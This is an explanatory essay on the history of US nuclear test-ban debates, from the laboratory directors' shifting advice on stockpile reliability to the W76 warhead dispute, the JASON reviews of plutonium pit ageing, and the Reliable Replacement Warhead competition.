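J. W. Rosengren had used some of the cases in a 1983 report to argue against a test ban, and Kidder had explained them in a reply, *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*. The W56, W58 and W68 warheads had not needed nuclear tests to reveal or correct their problems. The W45, W47 and W52 had entered the stockpile without adequate testing. Their later problems were a reason to test a design properly before deploying it, but did not show that a well-tested design would need more tests.

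The laboratory's own case histories give this explanation some support:

| Warhead | What happened, according to Miller and colleagues | What weakens it as evidence for continued testing |
|---|---|---|
| W45 | It gave half its expected yield in a test that simulated ageing | Livermore had developed it partly during the moratorium |
| W47 | Corrosion jammed a safety mechanism, so that many warheads would have been duds | Livermore had added the mechanism because the moratorium prevented tests of a safer primary |
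| W52 | Los Alamos changed the explosive after accidents in 1959 killed six people | The accidents happened during the moratorium, before production |
| W79 | Livermore needed a test to certify a design change | The change gave the warhead a capability that Livermore had knowingly fielded it without |
| W80 | The primary gave a small fraction of its expected yield in a test at low temperature | Los Alamos found the flaw before it deployed the warhead |
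| W84 | A warhead that had been deployed for a year gave a lower yield than expected | This was a recent design, and the case is hard to explain away |

According to Miller and colleagues, nine of the problem designs had entered the stockpile by 1964, when the laboratories were still dealing with the effects of the moratorium. Of 11 designs introduced after 1970, they listed three that had needed additional tests: the W79, W80 and W84. Only the W84 was a clear case of an unexpected problem in a deployed warhead, although they also mentioned a recent safety concern about another Livermore warhead that they could not name. The one-third figure is therefore accurate as a count of designs that had a problem and a test, but it exaggerates how often modern, finished designs turned out to be faulty.

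The W80 is still strong evidence for part of the laboratory's argument. Los Alamos had already tested the design successfully, and non-nuclear experiments at low temperature had shown no problem. Even after the failure, scientists could not reproduce it on a computer from basic physics. Kidder could reply that the laboratory had not finished testing the warhead. Miller and colleagues answered that no warhead is ever "thoroughly tested", because a design usually undergoes fewer than ten nuclear tests in its life and it is impractical to test every combination of age, temperature and damage. On this view, a country that stopped testing could not know which of its designs were good enough to keep.

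The W68, a submarine missile warhead, is the case closest to the question Congress had asked, because Livermore had rebuilt it. Routine inspection showed that the high explosive was decomposing. The laboratory substituted a more stable explosive that it had tried in an early version of the warhead, and replaced some other materials because their suppliers had gone out of business. A nuclear test of the rebuilt warhead gave a lower yield than the designers expected, and they never found the reason. But they judged the yield acceptable, and the warhead stayed in service with stricter maintenance.

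Both sides could cite this case in their favor. As Kidder said, inspection had found the fault and the rebuilt warhead was usable. But the test had also revealed an error that experienced designers had missed. Miller and colleagues took the error as evidence that nobody could copy an old warhead exactly, because specifications always leave out details that later prove important. Kidder and the scientists of 1978 could reply that Livermore had not tried to make an exact copy.

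The two sides agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that the laboratories had fixed most stockpile problems, including corrosion in the W58, without a nuclear test. They attributed this to the judgement designers had gained from earlier tests. If good judgement came from testing, the country had to keep testing to keep its experts, so the laboratory's technical argument was also an argument for preserving its way of working.

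### The University of California's review

The University of California ran Los Alamos and Livermore in 1987. After professors wrote to its president with concerns about the laboratories' part in nuclear testing, he asked the university's standing advisory committee on the laboratories to investigate. Its members spent many days at the two sites and saw classified evidence. They examined an accusation that the laboratories had deliberately designed warheads to need continued testing and concluded it was "not true".

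Miller and colleagues quoted this finding in the laboratory's defence. They also reported the committee's view that the laboratories had been preparing for a test ban, and that confidence in the stockpile could not have stayed as high without nuclear tests. These conclusions concern warhead design and planning for a ban, so they do not settle whether laboratory leaders had obstructed a ban in other ways, such as by lobbying a president.

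The committee had its own conflict of interest, because the university's president had appointed it to judge laboratories that the university managed. But the military's priorities are a good innocent explanation for designs that left little room for error. The Defense Department ranked small size and low weight above reliability in its requirements for a new warhead. It did not list durability until 1982, and then gave it no rank. The committee agreed that the laboratories could build more robust warheads if the military made this a priority and accepted more weight, larger size or less yield.

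### From "we must test" to "we cannot say that we must"

In a January 1993 report to Congress, President George H. W. Bush's administration repeated the claim about one-third of designs and asked for more than 15 tests over three years to develop backup warheads. But the 1992 moratorium was already in force, and President Clinton extended it in July 1993. Robert Barker, a former Livermore designer and Pentagon official, reproduced an extract from the report in *Statement by Dr. Robert B. Barker* (1999).

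Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997. *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*, a 2001 conversation with the writer Richard Rhodes published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, includes his account of how the laboratories' advice developed. In the spring of 1995, the three laboratory directors met government officials and military commanders in Omaha to explain what they could learn from tests of different sizes. Hecker recalled that they could do most of what the existing stockpile needed at one kiloton, but that the benefit declined at 500 tons and 100 tons. Los Alamos still valued experiments with a nuclear yield equal to only four pounds of explosive, while Livermore thought them less important. Most people at the meeting preferred a limit of a few hundred tons.

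General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, later asked the directors a narrower question, whether they absolutely had to test to keep the existing warheads safe and reliable. Hecker told him that he could not honestly say yes, but that he also could not promise the warheads would stay safe and reliable without tests. Hecker believed that Shalikashvili would have recommended testing if the three directors had called it indispensable.

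Hecker also worried that a future director would find it very hard to tell a president about a loss of confidence in a warhead. In his account, Shalikashvili's solution was the yearly report, because a director who had to report every year could give bad news more easily.

Clinton decided in August to seek a ban on tests of any yield. Hecker told the Energy Department that his laboratory would support the decision, but asked officials not to present him as an advocate of the treaty. On 25 September Clinton (1995) said in his *Statement on the Future of Federal Laboratories* that he could choose a complete ban because of "assurances" from the energy secretary and the directors that they could maintain the deterrent without testing. If Hecker remembered his own answer correctly, it was weaker than those assurances. The other directors may have been more confident, or the government may have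 presented an admission of uncertainty as a promise.

### Was the directors' support bought?

Clinton's statement also reported the results of a review of federal laboratories that he had ordered partly to find savings. He declared all three weapons laboratories essential, which protected Livermore's place as the second design laboratory, and called for stable funding for stewardship.

Victor Reis, the Energy Department official in charge of the programme, then argued that the government would have to pay if it wanted both a test ban and dependable warheads. Hecker spent many days helping him make this case to Congress and the White House budget office.

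The laboratories gained facilities they had wanted before the ban. In 1987, Miller and colleagues had asked for better equipment for studying implosions, a fusion research facility and more powerful computers, while warning that such tools had "only limited value" as preparation for stricter limits on testing. By October 1999, Livermore had a new supercomputer and was building the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser for fusion experiments. An advanced X-ray facility for studying implosions was also under construction. Bruce Tarter, Livermore's director, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that these tools were essential to replacing nuclear tests. But Tarter (1999) also complained in *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban* that funding for stewardship had fallen short of the request every year.

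Hecker acknowledged in the interview that some people accused him of selling out. He said that Senator Jon Kyl, who opposed the treaty, was disappointed in him for not taking a stand like Agnew's. It is well documented that the laboratories' support and the money came at about the same time, and that officials used the treaty to argue for the money, but no offer of funding in return for favourable advice is documented. Even without an offer, the directors could have foreseen what their laboratories would gain, because the stewardship plan already existed when Shalikashvili questioned them.

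Hecker explained that he would ideally have had a vigorous research programme and an occasional test. If he could have only one, he preferred the research, because it would attract scientists able to solve unexpected problems. He feared that a laboratory that merely fired a warhead now and then would end up with staff who could do only routine work. This is a serious argument about keeping warheads reliable, but it is also what one would expect from a director who wanted to preserve a great research laboratory.

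### Attacks from both sides

Supporters of testing thought the directors had yielded to the Clinton administration. Schlesinger, who had argued for a shorter ban in 1978, made the charge at a hearing on 27 October 1997, published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997). He said officials and directors had told Congress for years that testing was essential, and he had brought statements from six laboratory directors. "Suddenly, that testimony has changed," he said.

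Schlesinger's explanation was that the government had changed the question. It had asked the laboratories how they could best sustain confidence in the warheads once the country had promised to stop testing. It had never asked how to maximise confidence, to which he thought the obvious answer would have been periodic tests of one or two kilotons.

Hecker's account contradicts part of Schlesinger's, because in Omaha, before Clinton made his decision, the directors had explained the value of tests of various sizes. But Schlesinger was right that the laboratories then designed and defended stewardship under a rule that excluded testing.

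Some people inside the programme also seem to have had more doubts than its public supporters expressed. Thad Cochran, the Republican senator who chaired the hearing, said that nearly all the senior officials his staff had met would have preferred to delay joining the treaty until stewardship was more mature. One had told them, "We do not know if stockpile stewardship is good enough". Cochran chose the quotations and did not name the speakers, so they are weak evidence of how common such doubts were.

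Two years later, the Senate was about to vote on the treaty. At a hearing on 7 October 1999, Tarter gave stewardship an "excellent chance" of success if it had strong support, but said it was "not a sure thing". Paul Robinson, Sandia's director, was less optimistic, telling the senators that nobody could guarantee that stewardship would work, or even that anyone could prove it had worked.

Robinson (1999) opened his *Statement of C. Paul Robinson* by saying that the directors' testimony "is traditionally never vetted in advance". This keeps officials from editing a director's opinion before Congress hears it, and Robinson did criticise a treaty that his President wanted. Officials can also influence advice by deciding what a director is supposed to consider. For example, the directors had called stewardship the best way they knew to maintain warheads without testing, but Robinson said this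 was "in some sense a tautology" because their instructions were to consider only the case of no testing.

Kurt Gottfried, a Cornell University physicist who supported the treaty, also criticised this testimony. He argued in Nature in January 2000 that the directors had helped the Senate to reject the treaty. According to Physics World's *Physicist queries test-ban evidence to US Senate* (2000), he said they had all implied that ratification meant betting on unproven technology, although an earlier joint report from the laboratories had given nuclear tests only a minor role in establishing the condition of the warheads. He also accused Robinson of presenting political and military judgements as impartial scientific advice.

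The accusation against Robinson has some basis. Before discussing the warheads' reliability, he disputed the treaty's value for disarmament and for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. These were opinions about policy, not findings about the stockpile. He told the senators that the opinions were his own, and he was qualified to discuss these subjects because he had negotiated testing agreements with the Soviet Union.

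Gottfried's complaint fits Tarter less well. Tarter had stressed the risks, but his overall judgement was favourable. Hecker later said that John Browne, his successor at Los Alamos, had testified much as Hecker would have. He also said that Robinson's opposition had affected how people understood all three directors.

### Policy, evidence or incentives?

Barker asked the same committee what had changed since January 1993, when the government still considered testing necessary. He had worked at Livermore until that March, and he doubted that stewardship could ever give equal confidence. The answers over two decades were replies to different questions:

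| Year | Question | Laboratory leaders' answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Can you maintain adequate confidence under an indefinite ban? | No |
| 1987 | Would inspection and remanufacture be enough without tests? | Perhaps for a few years, but not in the longer term |
| 1995 | Do you absolutely have to test to keep the existing stockpile safe and reliable? | Hecker could not say yes, but could not promise success without tests |
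| 1999 | Will stewardship succeed without tests? | Probably, according to Livermore; possibly, according to Sandia |

New evidence does not explain the timing. Between January 1993 and August 1995 the laboratories carried out no nuclear tests, and the main stewardship facilities were still years away. The stockpile had changed more. It contained 28 designs in 1987, and by 1999 the government planned to keep only nine types. Tarter said that the remaining types all had thorough test records and showed no signs of catastrophic ageing. This strengthened Kidder's argument, which depended on keeping well-tested designs. But Tarter also reported that the warheads needed more maintenance than expected, and Barker recalled having to tell the defense secretary too often between 1986 and 1992 that a whole weapon type was unsafe or would not work.

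Policy best explains the timing. By 1995 testing had already stopped, and the country was not developing new warheads. The government had, in effect, adopted the condition that Bradbury, Garwin and Mark set in 1978, which was to preserve existing designs without trying to improve them. The directors could therefore change their answer without revising their technical opinion much. Hecker and Robinson still said that testing was the best way to check a warhead, but they no longer said that the country could not do without it.

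The directors were not simply repeating the President's policy, however. Agnew and Batzel opposed Carter's, and Robinson criticised Clinton's treaty in public.

The laboratories' incentives are also consistent with the record, but they changed at almost the same time as policy, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. In 1978 and 1987, a test ban threatened the laboratories' main activity with no guaranteed replacement. By 1995, their realistic choice was between a large research programme and decline. Incentives probably help explain the conditions the directors attached to their reassurances. Tarter's "excellent chance" depended on strong and sustained funding. That condition was technically reasonable, since the new methods needed expensive equipment, but it also supported the laboratories' requests for money.

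The experts' views did not always match their interests. Kidder contradicted his own employer. Barker still wanted testing after he had retired and Livermore no longer paid his salary. The directors may also have been cautious because they, unlike outside advisers, would have to answer for any serious fault found after they gave up testing.

If the laboratories did tilt their advice, the best evidence comes from 1987. Miller and colleagues answered the longer-term question with "a definite 'no'", although they had no trial of a well-funded alternative to support that certainty. They also overestimated how quickly expertise would decay. Seven years after the last test, Tarter reported that the laboratories had completed three annual certifications without finding a need for a nuclear test. But the stewardship programme was much larger than the remanufacture that Congress had asked about, and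 many veterans of testing were still at work, so these early years did not prove Kidder right about the long term.

### Since October 2025

President Trump reopened the question of nuclear testing, at least briefly, when he ordered the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, the arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Energy Department does this work and already tests weapons in many ways without nuclear explosions. The experts Losey (2025) cited in *Experts* expected other countries to respond to full American tests with their own, and so to catch up in nuclear knowledge. Hecker, by then no longer a laboratory director, made a similar argument in 2001. He opposed a return to regular testing because he thought it would free China to test and improve its weapons.

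The public has little evidence of what the current directors have advised, because their yearly letters are secret. Sandia's director signed her 2025 letter before Trump's statement, so it was not a response to it. Within days of the statement, the energy secretary ruled out nuclear explosions, so the directors may never have had to choose between standing by their earlier advice and supporting a President who wanted to test.

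Livermore's position is clearer, since it still plans to certify the newly made W87-1 without a nuclear test. In 1987, Miller and colleagues wrote that even remade copies of existing warheads would not inspire confidence without relevant nuclear tests and certification by people with test experience. Livermore now has much better computers and decades of additional experiments to support a different judgement. Its incentives have also reversed, because the W87-1 is its own design and requesting a nuclear test would put the programme at risk.

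## What happened when weapons scientists disputed the W76 warhead?

The arguments over testing concerned the whole stockpile, but in 2004 a few scientists charged that one warhead, the W76, the most numerous in the arsenal, would probably not work as intended. NNSA rejected the charge, as did Los Alamos, which had designed the warhead's explosive package. They argued mostly in secret, but some of those involved talked to reporters, so outsiders know something about how the weapons programme treated a dissenter.

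The Navy carries the W76 on its submarine missiles. The fullest public account of the dispute is Broad (2005), *A Fierce Debate on Atom Bombs From Cold War*, in the New York Times. Factories made about 3,400 W76s between 1978 and 1987, and in 2005 experts believed they accounted for 1,500 of the country's 5,000 active warheads. A design fault could therefore have affected 30% of the active arsenal at once.

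The W76 was extreme even among the compact warheads of the Cold War. A senior nuclear scientist told Broad that "it was the tightest design we had." The scientist would not be named, fearing retaliation for revealing confidential information.

### Two teams for one warhead

For some years each laboratory judged only its own designs. Pentagon officials pressed for a change after the Cold War, partly because they wanted fresh experts to look for flaws and partly because the number of experienced designers was shrinking. This led to dual revalidation, in which separate teams from Los Alamos and Livermore would each examine the same warhead in depth, starting with the W76.

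Each team had to study the warhead's design, test history and surveillance results, decide for itself whether the W76 could still meet its military requirements, and identify parts that needed replacing. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), the teams were less separate in their work on the non-nuclear parts, because both relied mainly on component specialists from Sandia's New Mexico site.

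Officials had high hopes for this arrangement. At a hearing on 29 October 1997, published as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1998), Senator Pete Domenici asked how experts would settle a disagreement about a warhead without a nuclear test. Harold Smith, who was responsible for atomic matters at the Pentagon, was certain that "every possible expert opinion is heard". He called dual revalidation "peer review such as the world has never seen". Victor Reis, who ran stockpile stewardship, said officials had been "very sensitive to minority opinion".

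However, Smith promised a hearing only for opinions that were technically based and truly expert. In a secret programme, the people who decide which opinions qualify are likely to be those whose work is being disputed.

The laboratories did not repeat the W76 review for the rest of the stockpile. In November 1999, a panel created by Congress wrote in its *FY 1999 Report* that the review had taken about three and a half years, which was "clearly too long" (Agnew, Foster and colleagues, 1999). The panel said that the laboratories would need more than 30 years to review every warhead type at that rate, and that the work had taken too much time from designers who were needed elsewhere.

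The panel still wanted a faster version of dual revalidation to continue. It said the proposed substitute was too limited and lacked true peer review. It also urged the laboratory directors to reward the search for possible failures, because a successful certification was an accurate one, "not necessarily favorable". This advice is more credible because it came from people with ties to the laboratories. Harold Agnew, who had directed Los Alamos while it developed the W76, was recommending more scrutiny of such designs.

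The laboratories nevertheless moved to smaller, less formal reviews, though in 2018 the U.S. Code still referred to evaluations by a "dual validation team".

### Morse and the meeting of March 2004

The physicist Richard Morse directed work on advanced bomb concepts at Los Alamos and led a separate laser fusion group there before leaving for the University of Arizona in 1976. He returned in 1996 to help with the W76 review. In his fusion research, he had found that tiny imperfections could grow rapidly and prevent the fuel from igniting. He argued that something similar would probably happen in the W76, because its designers had made one part of the explosive package extremely light. If that part failed too early, the warhead's second stage would not ignite, and the explosion would be much weaker than intended. Morse also alleged that officials had been hiding the problem for decades.

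Morse told Broad that the review team soon "disinvited" him, and he moved to Sandia. Broad gives no official account of Morse's departure, so the exclusion is an allegation. A review team might reasonably drop a member who kept raising a question that everyone else considered answered. But if Morse's account is right, the team removed its most persistent critic, probably before Smith assured the senators that officials heard every expert opinion.

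Morse raised the issue again in 2003, when NNSA was preparing to refurbish the W76. He led a group of four critics, three former Los Alamos scientists and one who still worked there. In March 2004 they met secretly at Los Alamos with laboratory and federal officials, including Everet Beckner, who ran NNSA's weapons programmes. Morse called the meeting "a verbal mud-wrestling match". He complained that the officials would not be candid, and said the critics had told them things they did not know.

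The dispute became public that July. Lewis (2005), in *W-76, Nuclear Testing and the Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*, credits the early reporting to John Fleck of the Albuquerque Journal, whose articles prompted one letter defending the warhead and another, from Morse, attacking it. Days after the first news reports, the director of Los Alamos scheduled a secret symposium on the "technical challenges" of understanding how the disputed part behaves. The publicity may have prompted the symposium when the March meeting had not, although the laboratory could have been planning it already.

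### The official reply

Beckner told Broad that the joint review by the two laboratories had found that the W76 "looks like a pretty good weapon". He said the 2004 meeting and later analyses had left him with "high confidence" that the design was good, the factories had built it properly and it would work if needed. Other officials pointed to the warhead's history of nuclear tests in Nevada. Beckner had spent a lot of his own time on the matter, and he said of the W76, "This is the one we worry about the most".

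The joint review is better evidence than an assurance from Los Alamos alone, because it included a rival laboratory. Both laboratories might also have gained work from a bad result. Agnew and colleagues recorded that each had been designing a possible replacement for the Navy's warheads since April 1995. A favourable finding protected Los Alamos's reputation but did not strengthen the case for those replacements.

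This evidence is limited because the public has only Beckner's summary of it. Outsiders do not know whether Livermore's team independently calculated the effect that worried Morse, or how much margin the team found.

The test record is also secret, but it is possible to work out roughly what it could and could not prove. Agnew and colleagues noted that the laboratories never designed their nuclear tests to measure reliability statistically, because they repeated too few of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Los Alamos had tested eight identical W76s and that all of them had worked. If f is the share of warheads that would fail, the chance of such a run is:

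chance of eight successes = (1 − f)⁸

| Share of warheads that would fail | Chance that eight tests would all succeed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 43% |
| 30% | 6% |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | About 1 in 390,000 |

Eight successes would be strong evidence against Morse's main claim, that the warhead would probably fail, but weak evidence against a failure rate of one in ten, which would still matter to anyone planning to use the weapon.

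Real tests differ from this example in ways that could support either side. Instruments can sometimes show how close a device came to failing, so one test may reveal more than whether the device worked. But the test devices may have been better made than warheads from a production line, which matters because Morse's argument was about small imperfections. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The W76 Warhead* (2007), an online reference page, reports that at least one development test had an unexpectedly low yield after the designers made a minor change. This suggests that the design was sensitive to small differences, but also that testing could expose the problem before production.

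Old test data could have tested Morse's theory more fairly than a face-to-face argument. If his calculations predicted failure for devices that had worked, they were flawed, but if they explained both the successes and the low yield, officials had a serious problem to address. The laboratories may have made this comparison in 2004, since Beckner mentioned further analyses, but he did not describe them.

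### A refurbishment, and perhaps a replacement

NNSA had begun planning the refurbishment around 2000, well before the critics' meeting. It expected to spend more than $2 billion between 2007 and 2017 to keep the warheads in service for another 30 years, mainly by replacing ageing parts. Beckner said the work could expand to include more fundamental design changes, though this was not the plan. He would not discuss whether NNSA might strengthen the part that Morse had criticised.

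He also said that the W76 was a candidate for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a programme Congress had mandated in 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Warheads*. Morse welcomed the government's interest, but it alarmed many supporters of arms control. Lewis observed that Morse's claims made the W76 "the perfect excuse" for people who wanted new warheads or a return to testing. NNSA denied that the warhead was flawed, but doubts about it helped the agency's case for a replacement.

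The refurbishment then ran into a different problem, because NNSA no longer knew how to make a classified material in the W76, code-named Fogbank. GAO reported in March 2009 that NNSA had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. In 2000 NNSA had considered a substitute that was cheaper and easier to produce. It dropped the idea because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, Los Alamos could not show conclusively with its computer models that the substitute would behave the same way, and the Navy preferred a material with a nuclear test record.

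The Navy's preference also shows why officials would have hesitated to correct the flaw Morse alleged. Any change to the disputed part would have made the old tests less relevant, and those tests were among officials' main reasons for confidence in the warhead.

In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems in its final batches of Fogbank. These problems delayed the first refurbished warhead from September 2007 to September 2008 and cost $69 million. This included $23 million to develop the substitute after all, because the computer models had improved.

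Even the first delivery was disputed. In February 2009 NNSA announced that the Navy had accepted a refurbished W76 into the stockpile. That spring the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported that the warhead was in pieces at the Pantex plant, and a Navy spokesman said the number delivered so far was "none". An NNSA spokesman defended the announcement, saying that a federal council had accepted the final design, so the weapon was technically part of the stockpile.

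Arms Control Wonk's *W76 Problems Seem Overblown* (2009) pointed out that the remaining delay came from the arming, fuzing and firing system, which is outside the explosive package. The delay therefore had no bearing on Morse's claim or on whether the laboratories could judge the package without tests. But the announcement matters for how far outsiders should rely on NNSA's public assurances, because most readers would have concluded from it that the Navy had the warhead, though the agency had a technical justification for its wording.

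In September 2009 the directors of Los Alamos and Sandia signed the final development report on the refurbished version, the W76-1. Los Alamos issued a separate letter certifying the warhead's yield, according to Sandia Lab News (2009). The two laboratories had designed the original W76, so the certification did not involve a new evaluator.

NNSA finished the programme in January 2019. The Department of Energy's *DOE AND NNSA Celebrate W76-1 Life Extension Program* (2019) called it "under budget and ahead of schedule". That may be true by the final targets, but GAO had found that the official cost estimate rose from $2.1 billion in fiscal year 2004 to $6.2 billion in 2005, then fell to $2.7 billion in 2006. NNSA had kept changing the number of warheads it planned to refurbish and the costs it included.

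### What could an outsider conclude?

Like the laboratories and NNSA, Morse had a stake in the dispute. He had staked his professional judgement on the flaw being real, and may have resented his treatment. He had no obvious financial motive and was challenging institutions that had employed him, which suggests he was sincere but does not show that his calculations were correct.

The public evidence counts against his strongest claim, made to Broad, that the warheads on the submarines were "at best unreliable and probably much worse". For that to be true, Livermore's team would have had to miss or excuse a gross defect in a rival's design, and everyone who relied on the nuclear tests would have had to draw the wrong conclusion from them.

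The milder claim that the W76 had little margin is much easier to believe. The anonymous scientist's description and the low yield during development both support it. Experts had also discussed strengthening the same part soon after testing stopped, several years before Morse joined the review. A warhead with a narrow margin can still work every time, so Beckner could have been right to be confident in the W76 while worrying about it more than any other warhead.

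Later reviews have not settled the matter in public. JASON's favourable 2005 report on margins covered the laboratories' assessment method in general. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2006) held a workshop for supporters and sceptics of the replacement programme, but it was unclassified, so participants could not use the decisive data. In January 2007 the Nuclear Weapon Archive knew of no work on Morse's point since the 2004 meeting, although Beckner had said that some analysis followed.

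A review process that began in 2008 has given Livermore's scientists another opportunity to examine Los Alamos's warheads. They use their own computer models and report to the Los Alamos director. The National Academies noted that the director chooses which issues they assess. It is not public whether any director has asked them about Morse's objection.

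## Were the laboratories' claims for new warheads and new plutonium cores borne out?

Morse thought officials were hiding a weakness in an old warhead. Other critics have instead accused the laboratories and NNSA of exaggerating the decay of old warheads to win work on new ones. The public can partly test this charge because Congress has several times asked for a review by JASON, whose members have the clearances to see the secret evidence, and short summaries of those reviews are public.

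### How long do pits last?

Plutonium is damaged by its own radioactive decay. Each decaying atom emits a helium nucleus and recoils, knocking neighbouring atoms out of place, and the helium collects in tiny bubbles. GAO explained in 2024 that these bubbles can alter the metal's strength and how a pit compresses. If the change is large enough, the primary will release too little energy to drive the secondary.

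The United States has made very few pits since 1989, so the age at which they fail determines when it needs a new factory. NNSA at first estimated that pits would last at least 45 to 60 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*. Most of the warheads date from 1979 to 1989, so by the lower figure the oldest of these would have reached their limit in 2024. Tri-Valley CAREs complained that the case for making new pits rested largely on that figure. NNSA wanted a plant that could make 125 to 450 pits a year, but Congress cancelled it in 2006, according to the Arms Control Association.

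Los Alamos and Livermore spent five years studying how plutonium ages. They analysed data from past nuclear tests of plutonium cores, or pits, of various ages, measured aged plutonium in the laboratory and simulated explosions using it. No pit was old enough to show the effects of a century, so they mixed some samples with plutonium-238, which decays much faster, so that the samples accumulated decades of damage in a few years.

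On 29 November 2006, NNSA announced in *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability Soon* (2006) that the laboratories had concluded most pits in most weapons would last at least 85 years. JASON's reviewers, Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007), judged in *Pit Lifetime* that most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years, and that the laboratories had clear remedies for the rest. They found no sign of the swelling that radiation causes in reactor metals. They were less sure about strength, which increased with age in slow tests at room conditions, because nobody knew whether this mattered in an implosion.

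The reviewers defined a pit's lifetime by the same comparison of margins and uncertainties that the laboratories use in the annual assessment. The pit reaches its limit when ageing has reduced the margin until it only equals the uncertainty. In simplified form:

minimum lifetime = (starting margin − uncertainty) / fastest credible loss of margin per year

Some invented numbers show how the estimate behaves:

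| Warhead | Starting margin | Uncertainty | Fastest credible loss per year | Minimum lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin, ageing poorly understood | 30 | 10 | 0.4 | 50 years |
| Large margin, ageing better understood | 30 | 10 | 0.2 | 100 years |
| Small margin, ageing better understood | 14 | 10 | 0.2 | 20 years |

In the first two rows the plutonium is the same, and the estimate doubles only because scientists have ruled out the faster rate of loss. A low minimum estimate can therefore result from limited knowledge alone, without any exaggeration. The third row shows why Hemley and colleagues considered ageing less important than the margin a warhead started with. A laboratory can widen a small margin without replacing the pit, for example by changing the gas that boosts the primary's yield.

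NNSA's first estimate of pit lifetime was also a minimum, and it became misleading only when people treated it as a forecast. The laboratories then produced the data that nearly doubled it, even though Los Alamos was about to start making new pits for the W88 and so had an interest in a short lifetime. Their producing that data counts against the charge of exaggeration. The laboratories also benefited, however, because the result showed that they could use stockpile stewardship to answer a hard question without nuclear tests.

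JASON's reviewers confirmed the laboratories' reasoning more than their data, because they relied on briefings by laboratory scientists and did not repeat the experiments. But they were less cautious than the laboratories, and advised them to report that most primaries would last more than a century.

### The more cautious letter of 2019

Hemley and colleagues expected the remaining research to need much less effort than in the previous three to five years. Early results seemed to justify this. In 2012 Livermore reported that its artificially aged samples had reached the equivalent of 150 years and continued to "age gracefully". The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the weapons programme, reproduced Livermore's account.

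In 2018 Senate appropriators asked for a new JASON study, including an estimate of minimum and likely pit lifetimes, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US plutonium pit production plans fail to satisfy Congress; further studies underway* (2018). JASON could not complete such a broad study in one summer, so NNSA and Senate staff agreed that it would begin with a letter. NNSA sent the letter, dated November 2019, to Congress in April 2020 (NNSA 2020).

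JASON's letter gave no estimates of pit lifetimes. It said that current assessments did not indicate "any impending issues for the stockpile", but that the laboratories might be applying their computer models to aged pits outside the range in which the models were valid. It found that the laboratories had not given ageing research enough priority over the previous decade. It also urged the government to re-establish pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible", mainly because of the time needed to rebuild factories and expertise. Even if all went well, some pits in the stockpile would be 80 years old by the time this was done.

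Critics who had welcomed the 2006 review disliked this one. Stephen Young of the Union of Concerned Scientists said that it "provides no data at all on anything", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* (2020). JASON had put its detailed findings in a secret appendix, so the public could not check them.

The wording of JASON's instructions also weakens the letter as independent support for a factory. One question was what prudent steps the country could take "in addition to re-establishing a pit manufacturing capability", so whoever wrote it had already assumed that the country would make pits again. JASON was free to disagree, but nobody had asked it to compare a new factory with waiting.

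The neglect of research after 2006 could be a subtler sign of bias than a false estimate, because an agency that wants a factory has little reason to pay for studies that may show the factory can wait. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) noted that NNSA had cut back the research and urged the agency to resume it. But JASON had expected the work to shrink, and NNSA had just received a reassuring answer, so it might reasonably have spent its money elsewhere.

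Congress then required a ten-year research plan, which NNSA submitted in 2021, estimating that the research would cost about $1 billion. In 2024 GAO reported that pits in the stockpile were older than any that scientists had evaluated in nuclear tests, and that uncertainties remained about how ageing affected each type of weapon.

JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), completed in March, reviews the first five years of the plan. Scientists began to observe some effects of ageing after 2010, but JASON found that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes gave no reason to doubt present performance. JASON expected updated assessments for each weapon by fiscal year 2030. The unclassified summary gives no new figure for pit lifetimes, so it neither confirms nor withdraws the estimate of a century.

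JASON still wanted the country to be able to make pits, but its reasoning had become more conditional, and it recommended production capabilities that "may be needed to provide options" if ageing caused problems later. It also warned that some statistical analyses of old data were "difficult, and risky" and needed rigorous outside review. Looking for signs of ageing in tests that had a different purpose requires many choices, and an analyst with a stake in the result could make choices that suit that interest without noticing.

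### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

In late 2004 Congress gave NNSA $9 million, which it had not requested, for a Reliable Replacement Warhead to improve "existing weapons and their components". All three laboratories went further, arguing in a joint paper that the country should replace its warheads instead of refurbishing them.

The case for new warheads rested on the narrow margins of the Cold War designs and on the warning that repeated refurbishment would gradually make them harder to certify. Linton Brooks, then head of NNSA, called the designs "very close to performance cliffs". Because missiles now carried fewer warheads, each new one could be heavier, and designers could use the extra weight for wider margins, safer explosives and better protection against unauthorised use. Supporters also hoped that a warhead that was easy to make would let the country keep fewer spares and run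 a smaller weapons complex. The work would also give young designers practice.

Two teams competed, one from Livermore and one from Los Alamos, each working with part of Sandia. Both planned to stay close to designs that had passed nuclear tests. The competition started in May 2005, and by February 2006 both teams were fully confident that their warheads would not need a nuclear test for certification, according to the Congressional Research Service. They did not finish their preliminary designs until the following month. NNSA chose Livermore's design in March 2007, mainly because it thought the design was more closely linked to past tests and would be easier to certify.

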